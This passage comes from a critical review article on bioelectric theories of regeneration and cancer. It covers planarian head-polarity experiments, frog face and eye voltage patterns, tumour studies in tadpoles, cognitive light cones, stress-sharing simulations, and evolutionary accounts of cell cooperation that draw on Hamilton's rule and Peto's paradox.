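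| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |
| Two-headed | Solvent only | 102 | All grew two heads |

Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, and their genes were unaltered. Yet the two-headed worms kept growing back with two heads when they were cut repeatedly over months, until they were too small to cut again.

Ordinary chemical cues may be enough to explain why these worms regrow two heads. Once a worm has a head at each end, the tissue behind both heads is presumably head-end tissue, with little Wnt signalling, so cutting off the heads leaves a trunk that is already symmetrical. Mature axolotl tissue likewise keeps positional information from the place it came from.

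When Durant and colleagues cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, as long as eight weeks after the first cut, almost a quarter grew two heads. The group calls all the normal-looking worms "cryptic", though most biologists would have counted them as animals on which the drug had failed. The outcome seems to be random for each piece, since two neighbouring pieces of one worm could grow different numbers of heads.

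The difference between a cryptic worm and a normal one is not visible in their anatomy. The cryptic worm's tail contained no hidden head tissue. A gene typical of tails was active there at the usual level, an early head gene was active only in the head, and dividing stem cells were distributed normally. Some of these comparisons used only five worms, and the researchers acknowledge that genes they did not examine could differ. Comparing all active genes would be a much better test than checking a handful of markers.

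An ordinary worm's head end is depolarised relative to its tail, but in cryptic worms that later grew a second head, the tail end was depolarised too. The dye shows voltage only in about the outermost 50 micrometres of the body, so deeper tissue may differ. The measurements also focused on comparing these worms with untreated ones. Comparing them with cryptic worms that grew one head would be more informative. If those worms' tails were just as depolarised, the voltage would indicate that a worm had been exposed to octanol but would not determine what it grows.

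The drug SCH-28080 provides better evidence, because when it changes the voltage, the outcome changes too. It inhibits a pump that exchanges hydrogen ions for potassium, and hyperpolarises planarian tissue. It returned a third of the two-headed worms to one head, and those worms stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. It also nearly abolished second heads in cryptic worms.

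Octanol alone cannot show that voltage is what these drugs have in common, because gap junctions carry small molecules as well as ions. In *Long-range neural and gap junction protein-mediated cues control polarity during planarian regeneration*, Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues implicated three innexins, the proteins that form gap junctions in planarians. Reducing all three also produces two-headed worms, so octanol is unlikely to work through some unrelated side effect, but small molecules could still explain the result.

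*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports a more direct comparison. Ivermectin opens chloride channels, and in water with the right amount of chloride it depolarises the tissue and produces worms with two heads. SCH-28080 hyperpolarises the tissue and can produce worms with no head. The drugs act on different proteins, yet their opposite effects on voltage lead to opposite effects on head formation, as one would expect if voltage itself matters. However, the review also notes that drugs acting on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine can produce both two-headed and headless worms.

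The effects of blocking gap junctions are not always permanent. In another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* found that octanol changed the shape of the regenerated head, sometimes to resemble the heads of other species. Popular Science's *Scientists Have Made Worms With Heads Resembling Other Species* reported that the heads returned to their usual shape after a couple of weeks. So if octanol rewrites a stored target in the first planarian, it apparently only disrupts how *G. dorotocephala* reaches its target, and the theory does not yet predict which effect will occur.

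Almost all of this work comes from Levin's laboratory. *Two-headed planaria*, a preprint by a single researcher, reports using gap-junction inhibitors to replicate the lasting two-headed form. Replicating the cryptic worms and their voltages would be more informative, because the cryptic worms, unlike the two-headed ones, do not yet have a plausible chemical explanation.

### Faces and eyes

The voltage pattern in frog embryos is more detailed than the one in planarians, which amounts to little more than which ends are depolarised. McCormick recounts in *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* that in 2009 members of Levin's laboratory left a camera running overnight on early frog embryos stained with a voltage dye. The next morning they saw regions of different voltage laid out like the face that would later form, a pattern Levin calls the "electric face". According to his review *The Multiscale Wisdom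 of the Body*, the pattern determines where genes for the different parts of the face become active, and altering it with drugs, light or added ion channels changes the face in predictable ways.

This is good evidence that voltage helps lay out the face initially, but it does not establish that the voltage pattern is the set point to which a tadpole's face later returns. The proton-pump treatment that Vandenberg and colleagues used also disrupted membrane voltage. If the early voltage pattern were the stored target, disrupting it should have changed the target, and the tadpoles should have kept their abnormal faces. Many of them corrected the defects, so either the voltage pattern recovered or something else guides the correction. Imaging the same tadpoles' voltages from the disruption until the face recovers could distinguish these possibilities.

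*Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos Exhibit a Consistent Bioelectrical Left-Right Asymmetry* (Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a strong hyperpolarisation that marks where a frog's eyes will form, usually the right one first. Related experiments produced complete eyes in places such as the gut and the tail.

Accounts differ on how the researchers produced the extra eyes. *The Bioelectric Code* attributes them to potassium channels that hyperpolarise cells, and says that depolarisation prevented eyes from forming, whereas *Genome‐wide analysis* attributes them to a channel that depolarises cells. Both could be right if an eye requires a particular range of voltage, which gut cells and skin cells would reach from different directions. That would suggest that voltage acts as a kind of code, but it is only a trigger if any large change in voltage is enough to produce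 an eye.

Either way, the treated cells received no plan of a lens or a retina. Biologists can also induce extra eyes in frogs and flies by activating a single gene, *Pax6*, and few would say that *Pax6* contains the shape of an eye. It starts a programme that the cells already have. The effect of a voltage also depends on where it occurs. *The Bioelectric Code* notes that planarians need depolarisation to regrow a head with its eyes, whereas frog eyes seem to need the reverse.

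### Instruction or permission

Biologists call a signal permissive if a process cannot go ahead without it, and instructive if it determines which of several outcomes occurs. *Bioelectricity and epimorphic regeneration* (2007) examines whether there is compelling evidence that cells use voltage as an instruction. It describes an instructive role as likely, but mechanistic insight as "sorely lacking". Levin's side has since made larger claims. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) describes physiological networks in the embryo as storing set points, and calls the higher-level control that emerges from such networks "causally instructive".

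Some of the evidence supports much less than that. *V-ATPase Proton Pumping Activity Is Required for Adult Zebrafish Appendage Regeneration* shows that fish need a proton pump to regrow a fin, which would also be true if the signal were merely permissive. Tadpoles can regrow a lost leg after a treatment that changes the voltage at the stump, but Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* points out that the applied change contained no information about toes or nerves. The planarian drugs affect which structure appears, so they pass the test for an instructive signal. But they select only between a head and a tail at each wound, which is one bit of information, and with octanol the outcome is random.

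Wnt signalling selects between the same two options. *An insight into planarian regeneration* reports that planarians grow extra heads when they lose β-catenin, a protein that carries the Wnt signal inside the cell. Durant and colleagues argue that voltage lies upstream of such gene networks, and one of their experiments fits this. They applied octanol from the second to the fifth day after cutting, when a tail gene was already active at the rear wound. By the fifth day, the gene's activity had disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in three more. In a 2019 study described in The Scientist's *Image of the Day*, the same laboratory changed the voltage pattern at the wound and again produced a two-headed worm. Genes involved in regrowth turn on about six hours after a cut, and the researchers identified electrical signals as an earlier step.

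But another finding that Durant and colleagues cite does not fit a simple chain from voltage to Wnt to head. SCH-28080 suppresses extra heads even in worms with reduced β-catenin. If voltage acted only by adjusting Wnt, hyperpolarising these worms should make no difference, because the Wnt signal is already down. The drug must therefore act at a later or parallel step. The simplest reading is that cells need to be depolarised to build a head, whatever signal triggers it, which would make voltage's role permissive. Voltage could play both roles at different times.

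The most informative recent evidence from another laboratory is also mixed. In *Bioelectric state transitions enable de novo feather bud formation in developing skin*, Harn, Yu and colleagues (2026) made feather buds form in normally bare regions of chick embryo skin, using a drug that interferes with calcium signalling at 2 or 5 micromoles per litre. Calcium activity fell in the first hour, then rose above its original level over the next two days, apparently because the cells made more ion channels to compensate. Electric current, which normally flows outward in bare skin, began to flow inward before the buds appeared. Adding a potassium-channel blocker nearly eliminated the currents and suppressed the buds.

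Harn and colleagues conclude that the skin must reach a "permissive bioelectric state" before the usual feather signals, including β-catenin, become active. Different combinations of drugs also changed the number, size and shape of the buds, so the electrical state influences how the buds form as well as switching the process on. But the electrical state did not specify a feather, since the skin used the same chemical signals as it does elsewhere on the body. The group measured calcium and currents, while Levin's theory is mainly about patterns of resting potential.

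Critics of the 2017 study have focused on memory. In PBS's *Bioelectricity's Potential*, Carrie Adler, who studies planarians at Cornell University, objects that current knowledge of the electrical currents between cells does not explain how a brief disturbance causes a lasting change. She and other sceptics expect a lasting change in genes or gene activity, and say nobody has clearly linked the electrical signals to one. Jochen Rink, a planarian researcher at the Max Planck Institute of Molecular Cell Biology and Genetics, accepts that such signals probably matter outside the brain and asks how they fit with other mechanisms. Anna Huttenlocher of the University of Wisconsin–Madison notes that briefly blocking chemical signals can also have lasting effects on healing.

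Levin replies to objections of this kind in Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*. He says that networks of cells can hold stable electrical states, as memory circuits do, and that longer-term storage may involve the cell's internal skeleton and gene activity. Different channels and ions can produce the same anatomical result as long as the voltage is right, so he thinks voltage is the proper level for intervention. He also says that voltage works in at least three ways. The electric face is a map that resembles the finished structure. The planarian pattern represents heads and tails without looking like them. Other signals are simple triggers to build whatever belongs at that location.

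This partly answers Adler. The model with two stable voltages shows that a brief disturbance can have a permanent effect without any change to the genes, so her objection is not fatal. But the model shows only that this is possible, and *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture*, a 2026 review, points out that the experiments do not show that an altered voltage must itself persist to cause the later change. If gene activity can provide the long-term storage, as Levin allows, his position is much closer to that of his critics than the talk of electrical memory suggests.

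Tissues could still be described as agents under the weaker reading. Cells might coordinate through voltage and store the record of the body's shape elsewhere, for instance in a Wnt gradient. But that reading would not support the claim that changing the voltage pattern changes the tissue's goal.

To establish the stronger claim, researchers would have to choose a new voltage pattern, predict the anatomy it will produce, impose the pattern on a tissue, and obtain that anatomy. The effect should disappear when the drug or channel is present but something else holds the voltage at its normal value. Light-controlled channels make this feasible in frogs. Durant and colleagues had no way to add channels in planarians, which is why much of the argument about worms still depends on drugs.

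## How small goals combine into larger ones, and cancer as the reverse

Electrical coupling might explain how cells exchange information, but not why a cell that regulates its own acidity and energy supply should work toward the shape of a limb. Levin proposes that a cell acts on whatever disturbs it, and that once it is connected to other cells, distant problems begin to disturb it too, so its cognitive light cone grows. He regards cancer as the reverse of this process.

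### What the light cone measures

In physics, the light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from the event could reach. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, applied the image to the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. This definition mixed a system's goals with the range of its senses. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* separates the two and uses the distances only for the size of the goals a system can represent and work toward. Lyons and colleagues keep this version but measure the size of a goal in any suitable quantity, not only in space and time.

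The distinction matters because senses, effects and goals can differ enormously in scale. A person can see a star without wanting to change anything about it. Cyanobacteria filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen, but none of them was regulating the atmosphere.

A bacterium fits the definition well. It swims toward more sugar by comparing the current concentration with that of a moment ago, so its goal concerns the water at its surface over a few seconds. Its goal stays that small even if it swims thousands of times its own length.

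The size of a thermostat's light cone is harder to determine. Moving the thermostat from a cupboard to a warehouse would seem to enlarge the cone without changing the device itself. The cone's extent in time is a bigger problem. A thermostat neither remembers nor predicts, which suggests a cone of almost no duration, yet it may hold a building at 20 °C for thirty years. Levin says normal tissue has a time horizon of decades because its repair processes maintain a body for up to a century. By that standard, the thermostat has a horizon of thirty years. If only prediction counts, a regenerating limb may have a short horizon too, because its cells may just be correcting the present error.

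An ant colony shows how one cone can contain others. A worker responds to scents and to the ants she meets, while the colony maintains a nest that is much larger than she is and can outlast her. We can test whether the colony has a large goal of its own the same way we test tissues, by asking whether it would correct a nest whose overall shape was wrong even if every worker's immediate surroundings looked normal.

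Lyons and colleagues use a chess engine to show that a light cone need not lie in physical space. A good engine pursues its goal further into the tree of possible moves than any human can. But a beginner and an engine have the same goal, checkmate, and differ in how far ahead they can plan. That seems closer to a difference in reach than in the size of the goal. Moves also can't be converted into metres, so nobody can say whether the engine's cone is larger than a limb's.

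Levin calls the light cone scheme semi-quantitative. One could try to measure a system's cone by disturbing the system at increasing distances and delays, and recording which disturbances it works to undo. However, a system that leaves a disturbance alone may not have the goal of undoing it, or may be unable to sense it or correct it, so this method would show only how far the most limited of the three extends. The light cone is more useful for comparing a cell on its own with the same cell in a tissue than for ranking thermostats, ants and chess engines.

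### Stress signals without a sender

Levin uses "stress" to mean a system's response to the difference between its current state and its set point. A cell on the wrong side of a tissue can get stuck because the cells in its way are already where they should be and have no reason to move. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024) proposes that the misplaced cell leaks the molecules that signal its stress. Its neighbours use the same molecules, so they respond as if the stress were their own. Each cell acts only to lower its own stress, but as a result the neighbours become more mobile and let the misplaced cell pass. Once it arrives, the leak stops and they become less mobile again.

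This works because the signal carries no mark of where it came from. When a molecule binds to a receptor on the outside of a cell, the cell can in principle respond to it as an external signal. A molecule that comes through a gap junction mixes with the cell's own molecules, and nothing marks it as foreign. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls this "wiping of ownership", and Lyons and colleagues call it memory anonymization, because such signals can also carry traces of a neighbour's past. The same is true of voltage, since a coupled cell's voltage alone doesn't show how much of it came from its neighbours.

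Because stress signals are anonymous, however, a cell responding to one cannot tell where the trouble is or which way to move, so the tissue needs another signal to provide direction. There is also little evidence so far of stress sharing in real tissue. Shreesha and Levin point to one stress protein, HSP90, which also occurs outside cells, but they describe the molecular mechanisms as largely unknown.

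### Two simulations

In *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) asked whether evolution could turn cells that only need energy into a tissue that builds a pattern. Their simulated tissue is a grid of cells (the published scores imply 81) that must form blue, white and red stripes, like the French flag. Every cell runs a copy of the same neural network, which controls the cell's gap junctions and how much it sends of two molecules. The level of one determines a cell's colour. The other, called "stress", has no built-in effect, but the cells can evolve to use it.

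Each cell starts with 70 units of energy, loses 0.8 at every step, and gains energy in proportion to how much of its whole stripe is correct. The researchers bred populations of 350 for 250 generations, favouring the tissues that came closest to the flag within 100 steps.

The tissue the researchers studied most closely reached 94.4% of the pattern on average, but only 67.3% when they held its stress at zero. It could also repair damage that its ancestors had never encountered. When the researchers turned two columns of red cells white, the tissue restored them within ten steps, but it died when they changed the entire red stripe.

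But of ten evolved tissues that solved the problem, that tissue was the only one that needed stress, and three did better without it. Across all ten, blocking stress lowered the average score only from 93% to 91.5%. The tissue that needed stress coped better when the target changed partway through development, scoring 89% against an average of 73% for the other nine. This hints that shared stress helps tissues cope with unexpected changes, but one tissue is too little evidence to establish it.

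The programmers, not the cells, supplied the larger goal, by rewarding each cell for the state of its whole stripe. They also gave each cell's network direct readings of the size of its connected group of the same colour and of how far that size was from the target. Biologists know of nothing in an embryo that gives cells such readings. The simulation therefore shows that selection can make cells use information about a large goal once they have it, but not how they would get it.

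Pio-Lopez and colleagues also noticed that their tissues sometimes remodelled themselves suddenly after a long quiet period, and they looked for the same behaviour in planarians. They followed 181 worms that had grown back without heads after a drug blocked a growth signal. More than four weeks after they were cut, 22% of the worms changed shape without further treatment, and most of those regained a normal single-headed body. The group did not measure stress in the worms, so this result is not evidence that stress caused the change.

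Shreesha and Levin simulated the problem of the stuck cell. Black and white cells on a 30 × 30 grid had to rearrange themselves into a smiling face, and a cell was stressed if it had the wrong colour for its position. In one population, stressed cells could get past settled cells by sharing their stress with them. In another, stressed cells could move but stopped when they met a settled cell. In a control population, no cell could move, and only mutation and selection improved the starting pattern.

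The population that shared stress produced a perfect face by about generation 400. After 1,000 generations, the immobile population scored 0.975 out of 1, and the population that moved without sharing stress scored 0.91. Limited movement had improved that population's results early, but its genomes barely evolved afterwards. On a 50 × 50 grid, sharing stress gave no advantage over immobility within 1,000 generations.

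In this program, however, "sharing stress" means that a settled cell opens a tunnel, lets the traveller through and closes again. So the comparison shows that cells sort themselves better if they can get past each other. A control population whose cells could always tunnel, without any stress signal, would show whether the signal itself helps. Settled cells also broadcast the locations of misplaced neighbours, which directs the travellers in a way that an anonymous signal could not.

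Shreesha and Levin conclude that sharing enlarges the light cone, from a radius of 5 cells to 30 at the start of development. They measured the range of a cell's effects, meaning how far away it could dislodge another cell. Every cell in both populations had the same set point, which was the right colour at its own position.

They also could not guess the target from a map of the stress, and they suggest that such goals are hidden from outside observers. That depends on what the observer can see, since anyone who knew each cell's colour and which cells were misplaced could work out the whole face by reversing the misplaced cells' colours.

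### Cancer as a smaller self

The bioelectric theory of cancer has four premises:

1. A healthy cell helps to build and maintain organs because its gap junctions give it access to a set point that the whole network stores.
2. An oncogene, meaning a gene that promotes cancer when it is mutated or overactive, can cut the cell off from this network. So can lasting stress.
3. The cell then keeps only the small goals it inherited from single-celled ancestors, so it feeds, divides and moves to wherever conditions are better.
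4. The rest of the body is now just its environment, which it exploits as any organism would.

Evolutionary biologists often describe a cancer cell as a cheat that takes from the body without contributing. Levin replies that normal cells are equally selfish but serve a larger self. Lyons and colleagues write that cancer cells are "not more selfish than normal cells, they just have smaller selves".

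Lyons and colleagues count whatever an agent tries to control as, in an important sense, part of the agent, so a cell with smaller goals has a smaller self by definition. But experiments can test the claim that disconnection causes cancer. If it does, disrupting communication should make cells without mutations cancerous, and restoring it should make cells with cancer-causing mutations behave normally. The theory also depends on the electrical account of body shape, because a cell can lose the target by losing contact with voltage patterns only if those patterns store it.

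### Changing the voltage of tumours in tadpoles

Tumour cells tend to be depolarised. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives −60 mV for normal human breast cells and −13 mV for breast cancer cells from patients. Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, reviewed 26 studies and found a similar difference in many kinds of tumour. Liver cancer stem cells, for example, were at −7 mV and the comparison cells at −23 mV. But healthy cells also depolarise as they prepare to divide, so the voltage could be a result of rapid division. Experiments that change the voltage are therefore more informative than measurements of it.

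Levin's group produced tumours in *Xenopus* by injecting embryos with RNA for a mutant human gene, *KRAS*. The injected cells divide quickly and form lumps that attract blood vessels and disrupt the tissue around them. In work published from 2013 onwards, Brook Chernet and Levin found that they could tell where a lump would form, before the lump was visible, by looking for a depolarised patch. Adding any of several hyperpolarising ion channels made the lumps less common, even though the cells still made plenty of the cancer-causing protein.

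Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, then gave the cells either a proton pump or a channel for positive ions, both of which hyperpolarise cells in response to light. After 24 hours of flashing light, 32% fewer embryos with the pump and 31% fewer with the channel developed tumours, compared with embryos that had the same protein but no light. When the researchers turned on the light only after tumours had formed, 31% more tadpoles lost them than in the unlit group.

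The lit and unlit embryos carried the same added protein, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference. Both proteins move mostly protons, so the light may have changed the cells' acidity as well as their voltage. But the earlier results with several other channels make it unlikely that acidity explains the whole difference.

Voltage could also affect tumours without involving a body plan. Desoyer and colleagues describe how depolarisation rearranges charged fats in the membrane, which helps K-Ras, the protein made from *KRAS*, to cluster and switch on a growth pathway. Since a mutant K-Ras caused the tadpole tumours, hyperpolarisation may simply have weakened its signal.

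That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (Chernet and Levin, 2014) reports that hyperpolarising cells in distant parts of the tadpole reduced tumours. But the proposed mechanism is chemical. According to *Xenopus Models of Cancer*, hyperpolarisation may cause tumours to take up more butyrate, a small fatty acid that changes gene activity and slows cell division. Neither explanation requires a tumour cell to regain access to a stored anatomical goal.

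The best evidence that cancer-like behaviour can begin without a mutation comes from pigment cells. When researchers depolarised a particular group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, pigment cells around them began to behave like metastatic melanoma. This supports the prediction that disrupted signalling is enough to cause such behaviour. But it is an odd example of cells dropping out of a collective, because the pigment cells were still responding to signals from other cells, and in each tadpole either all of them changed or none did. Levin himself presents this as cells making a decision as a group.

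### Tumours that stay connected

Gap junctions allow a more direct test. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) found nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts, though they also cite a good deal of evidence in its favour. Most clinically relevant tumour cells make less connexin, the protein that forms gap junctions in vertebrates, and mice that lack one type of connexin develop 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours.

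The researchers injected the oncogene together with two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one too large. In all five embryos examined, the small dye had spread from the tumour into the surrounding tissue, so the tumour cells were still connected to the body. When the researchers then blocked gap junctions with a defective connexin, the share of embryos with tumours fell by 6.6% if the block was on the tumour's side, and by 15.8% if it was only on the opposite side. Adding a connexin that keeps junctions open raised the share by 6.4% to 11.4% when it was on the opposite side or throughout the body, but had no significant effect when it was only on the tumour's side.

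If losing contact with the body causes cancer, blocking contact should have led to more tumours. Chernet and colleagues call the result unexpected and suggest that gap junctions can also carry signals that promote tumours. They modelled voltage signals passing between the left and right sides of the embryo and predicted that connections along this axis would matter most. Further experiments agreed with this prediction. The theory can accommodate the result, but it must then specify which signals pass along which paths, rather than simply claim that lost contact causes cancer.

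Human tumours raise the same difficulty. The paper also cites evidence that breast cancer and melanoma cells use connexins to spread. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that cancer cells communicate and cooperate. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* describes how tumours recruit blood vessels and reprogram nearby healthy cells, and interprets a tumour as an attempt to become multicellular again. Levin places teratomas, which can contain teeth and hair, somewhere between a cell and an organ.

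A light cone of intermediate size could fit all these cases. But that would mean many cancer cells have not returned to the goals of a single cell, and the theory would need a way to predict how far a given tumour's goals will shrink.

Mutations matter in any explanation of cancer. The tadpole tumours began with a mutant gene, and hyperpolarisation prevented only about a third of them. *Cancermorphic Computing* itself cites mutation and the selection of resistant cells as the reason tumours can adapt to treatment. Mutation and disconnection are compatible explanations if disconnection is usually caused by mutations, as Lyons and colleagues allow. Disconnection would then be one step in the disease rather than its original cause, and reversing it could still work as a treatment.

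### From tadpoles to patients

Tadpoles are a favourable test for such a treatment. The injected RNA that causes their tumours breaks down, whereas a human tumour cell carries its mutations in its DNA and keeps making the faulty proteins. The tadpole tumours also grow in an embryo, and biologists have known for decades that embryonic tissue can make cancer cells behave normally.

The light-sensitive channel would not carry over directly to mammals, either. Opening it hyperpolarises frog embryo cells because the embryo develops in water with few ions. The same kind of channel depolarises mammalian neurons, which sit in much saltier fluid. Chernet and colleagues report that three drugs for human cancers failed to remove tadpole tumours that responded to light. They take this as a sign that the method is promising, but it could equally mean that these tumours are a poor model of human ones.

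Much of the human evidence that Desoyer and colleagues tabulate comes from cultured cells. Hyperpolarising one line of stomach cancer cells stops them at the stage when they copy their DNA. This suggests that voltage helps to control division in human cells too, but cells in a culture dish have no organ to rejoin. Lyons and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Masahiro Hitomi and others as a bioelectric intervention that reduced tumour growth. That study used drugs to block the gap junctions of stem cells from glioblastoma, a brain cancer. It is therefore better evidence that connections between cells can help a tumour than that restoring them would cure one.

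In April 2026, Lyons and colleagues still described drugs that target bioelectric channels as a possible future treatment. A month later, Desoyer and colleagues listed standardised voltage measurements, and tests that a drug has its intended electrical effect, among the steps needed before clinical use. Doctors already treat glioblastoma with tumour-treating fields, weak alternating electric fields from electrodes on the scalp. The review includes these fields among the physical means of altering membrane voltage. But they are usually thought to help by disrupting dividing cells, which would not require any cell to recover a larger goal.

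## How shared genes and enforcement keep cells cooperating

Evolutionary biologists start by asking why cells would give up reproduction when natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself. A skin cell, for example, comes from an unbroken line of cells that all divided successfully, yet it will leave no descendants outside the body. The standard answer has two parts. The cells of a body carry the same genes, so a cell that helps the body reproduce also spreads copies of its own genes. And because mutation keeps producing cells that no longer benefit in this way, bodies have evolved ways to stop them.

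### Hamilton's rule in a body of clones

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the first part in 1964. According to his rule, a gene that makes its bearer help another individual can spread if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. The relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for strangers.

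Suppose a skin cell gives up one descendant of its own (c = 1), which lets the body's eggs or sperm leave three more (b = 3). In a clone, the gene for helping spreads because 1 × 3 is greater than 1. With the same numbers, it would also spread among full siblings (0.5 × 3 = 1.5 > 1), but not among half-siblings (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 < 1).

Now suppose a mutation disables this gene in one cell. The cell's descendants still share nearly all their DNA with the rest of the body, but r depends only on the gene whose spread is in question. The other cells don't carry the mutant version, so r = 0 for the mutant lineage, and 0 × 3 is less than 1. A mutant cell that helped the body would leave one fewer descendant without spreading the mutant gene, so selection within the body favours mutants that keep their resources and divide.

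The mutant cells are still clones of each other, however. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that cells in advanced cancers may evolve to cooperate again, because clusters that produce growth factors or attract blood vessels do better than clusters that don't. Hamilton's rule therefore explains cooperation inside tumours quite easily, but it is hard to explain with the theory that cancer cells' goals have shrunk to those of a single cell.

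Richard Watson of the University of Southampton sees a gap in explanations of this kind. *Evolutionary biology offers new perspectives on designing AI* reports his argument that selection on separate cells cannot explain how they came to form a body, because becoming part of one is not in their interest. Selection on bodies cannot explain it either, he argues, because bodies must already exist for selection to act on them. Hamilton's rule fills part of this gap, because daughter cells that stay attached after dividing are a clone with r = 1 before anything like a body exists. But the rule takes the benefit b as given, so it does not explain how the attached cells come to do anything useful together.

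### Starting from one cell

Not every multicellular body is a clone. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives as separate amoebae until food runs out, when they crawl together into a slug. Some of its cells die to form a stalk, and others become spores. If the slug contains equal numbers of two unrelated clones, average relatedness is 1/2, and natural selection still favours helping, given the figures above. With four clones, relatedness falls to 1/4 and selection no longer favours helping. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes amoebae that take advantage of such mixtures. Cells that don't make the molecules holding the slug together end up toward its back, where they are more likely to become spores.

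An animal that grows from a fertilised egg avoids this problem because all its cells start out as one clone. The one-cell stage also exposes cheats to selection. A cheating amoeba can join a slug full of helpers in every generation, but an egg with a cheating mutation produces a body in which every cell is a cheat, with no helpers to exploit. Such bodies do badly against others, so the mutation disappears.

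Early in development, many animals, including humans, also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. After that, a mutation in a liver cell cannot pass to the animal's offspring, however well the mutant cell does in the liver. This separation can fail in the green alga *Volvox*, whose colonies consist of large reproductive cells and thousands of small swimming cells. In one kind of mutant, the small cells start out normally but then enlarge and become reproductive.

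Some organisms lack these protections. Laboratory planarians often reproduce by tearing themselves in two, which passes on many stem cells at once. The evolutionary account therefore predicts more conflict among their cells. Researchers have repeatedly found tumours in planarians, as Aktipis and her co-authors note, and some of these tumours quickly kill the animal. Yet planarians are among the most reliable regenerators. Either they enforce cooperation unusually well, or conflict between cells matters less than the account suggests.

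### How mutation brings conflict back

A body stays a perfect clone only until its cells make their first copying error. In the multistage model of cancer, a cell becomes cancerous once it has collected a particular set of mutations. Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, uses this approximation for the risk, which holds when the risk is small:

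p = C (u k T)^M

C is the number of stem cells at risk, u the mutation rate per division, k the number of divisions per year, T the time in years, and M the number of mutations a cancer requires. M is in effect the number of safeguards that must fail.

For bowel cancer in the rock hyrax, a three-kilogram mammal, Nunney's figures imply about 10 million stem cells that divide 73 times a year for 11 years, with u = 4 in a million and M = 4. Then ukT is about 0.0032. Its fourth power is about one in 10 billion, so the risk across all the cells is about 0.1%. Nunney chose u to produce this risk. If one safeguard fewer had to fail, the risk would be about 300 times higher.

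### Enforcement

Biologists use the term policing when a group makes cheating less beneficial to the cheater. Suppose a mutant cell gains one extra descendant by not helping, but the body kills half of all such cells, and each cell killed loses four descendants. The average loss is two, which is more than the gain of one, so cheaters leave fewer descendants on average than helpers. Policing works even when relatedness (r) is zero, so it could in principle restrain agents that share no genes, including AI agents.

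The first barrier is a set of limits on division. A typical cell needs signals from other cells before it divides, and it stops dividing when crowded. The ends of its chromosomes also shorten with each division, so it eventually stops dividing unless it makes telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds those ends. Rodent species heavier than 10 kg suppress telomerase in their body cells, according to *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025). Naked mole rats, which are small but live for decades, have cells that are unusually sensitive to crowding.

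If a cell's DNA is damaged, a protein called p53 can stop it from dividing or make it kill itself. Programmed cell death is older than animals, and Aktipis and colleagues trace it to single-celled organisms that used it mostly to defend against infection.

Cells also eliminate each other. In fruit-fly larvae, cells with a certain defect in their protein-making machinery survive when all their neighbours share it, but die next to normal cells. Biologists call this cell competition. It usually removes weak cells, but it can also favour a cheat. Fly cells with extra Myc, a protein that promotes growth, cause their normal neighbours to die.

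Immune surveillance catches some of the cells that get past these barriers. Most cells display fragments of their own proteins on surface molecules called MHC class I, and immune cells kill cells that display abnormal fragments.

Tissue architecture limits how much a mutant cell can gain. In the lining of the gut, stem cells sit at the bottom of small pits, and their daughter cells move upward until the gut sheds them a few days later. A mutation in a daughter cell usually leaves the body with that cell. In plants, rigid walls hold each cell in place, which may be why plant tumours rarely spread.

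### What cheating looks like across species

Complex multicellular bodies have evolved independently at least seven times, in animals, plants, fungi and several groups of algae. Aktipis and colleagues looked for cancer and similar growths in each of these groups. They define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cell a fitness advantage, without implying that the cell has a strategy. They sort the rules into five kinds:

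| What cells normally do | How cells cheat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit their division | Divide without control | "Fluffy" mutants of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* ignore growth inhibitors and overgrow neighbouring colonies |
| Die when they should | Survive | Some fruit-fly tumours become immortal |
| Specialise | Stay or become unspecialised | Coral tumours lose their specialised cells |
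| Share resources | Take more than their share | Dense blood vessels grow into earthworm tumours |
| Maintain the shared surroundings | Destroy them | Tumours in clams break out of the reproductive organs into the surrounding tissue |

Failure to specialise was the most widespread type of cheating reported, appearing in every form of multicellularity. This pattern is real, but it does not by itself favour the evolutionary account, because a theory in which cancer is disordered development would also predict disorganised lumps of unspecialised cells. In most cases the researchers inferred cheating from how a growth looked and had no measurement showing that its cells out-reproduced their neighbours.

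### Large animals and Peto's paradox

A better test is whether animals that need more enforcement have more of it. An African elephant weighs over 1,300 times as much as a hyrax and reproduces until about 65. With the hyrax's safeguards, Nunney's formula gives p ≈ 1,700 for bowel cancer, which is the average number of bowel cancers an elephant would start by the end of its reproductive years, rather than a probability. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, M must rise by 3.6, which amounts to about two extra tumour-suppressor genes, because a cell has two copies of each and must lose both.

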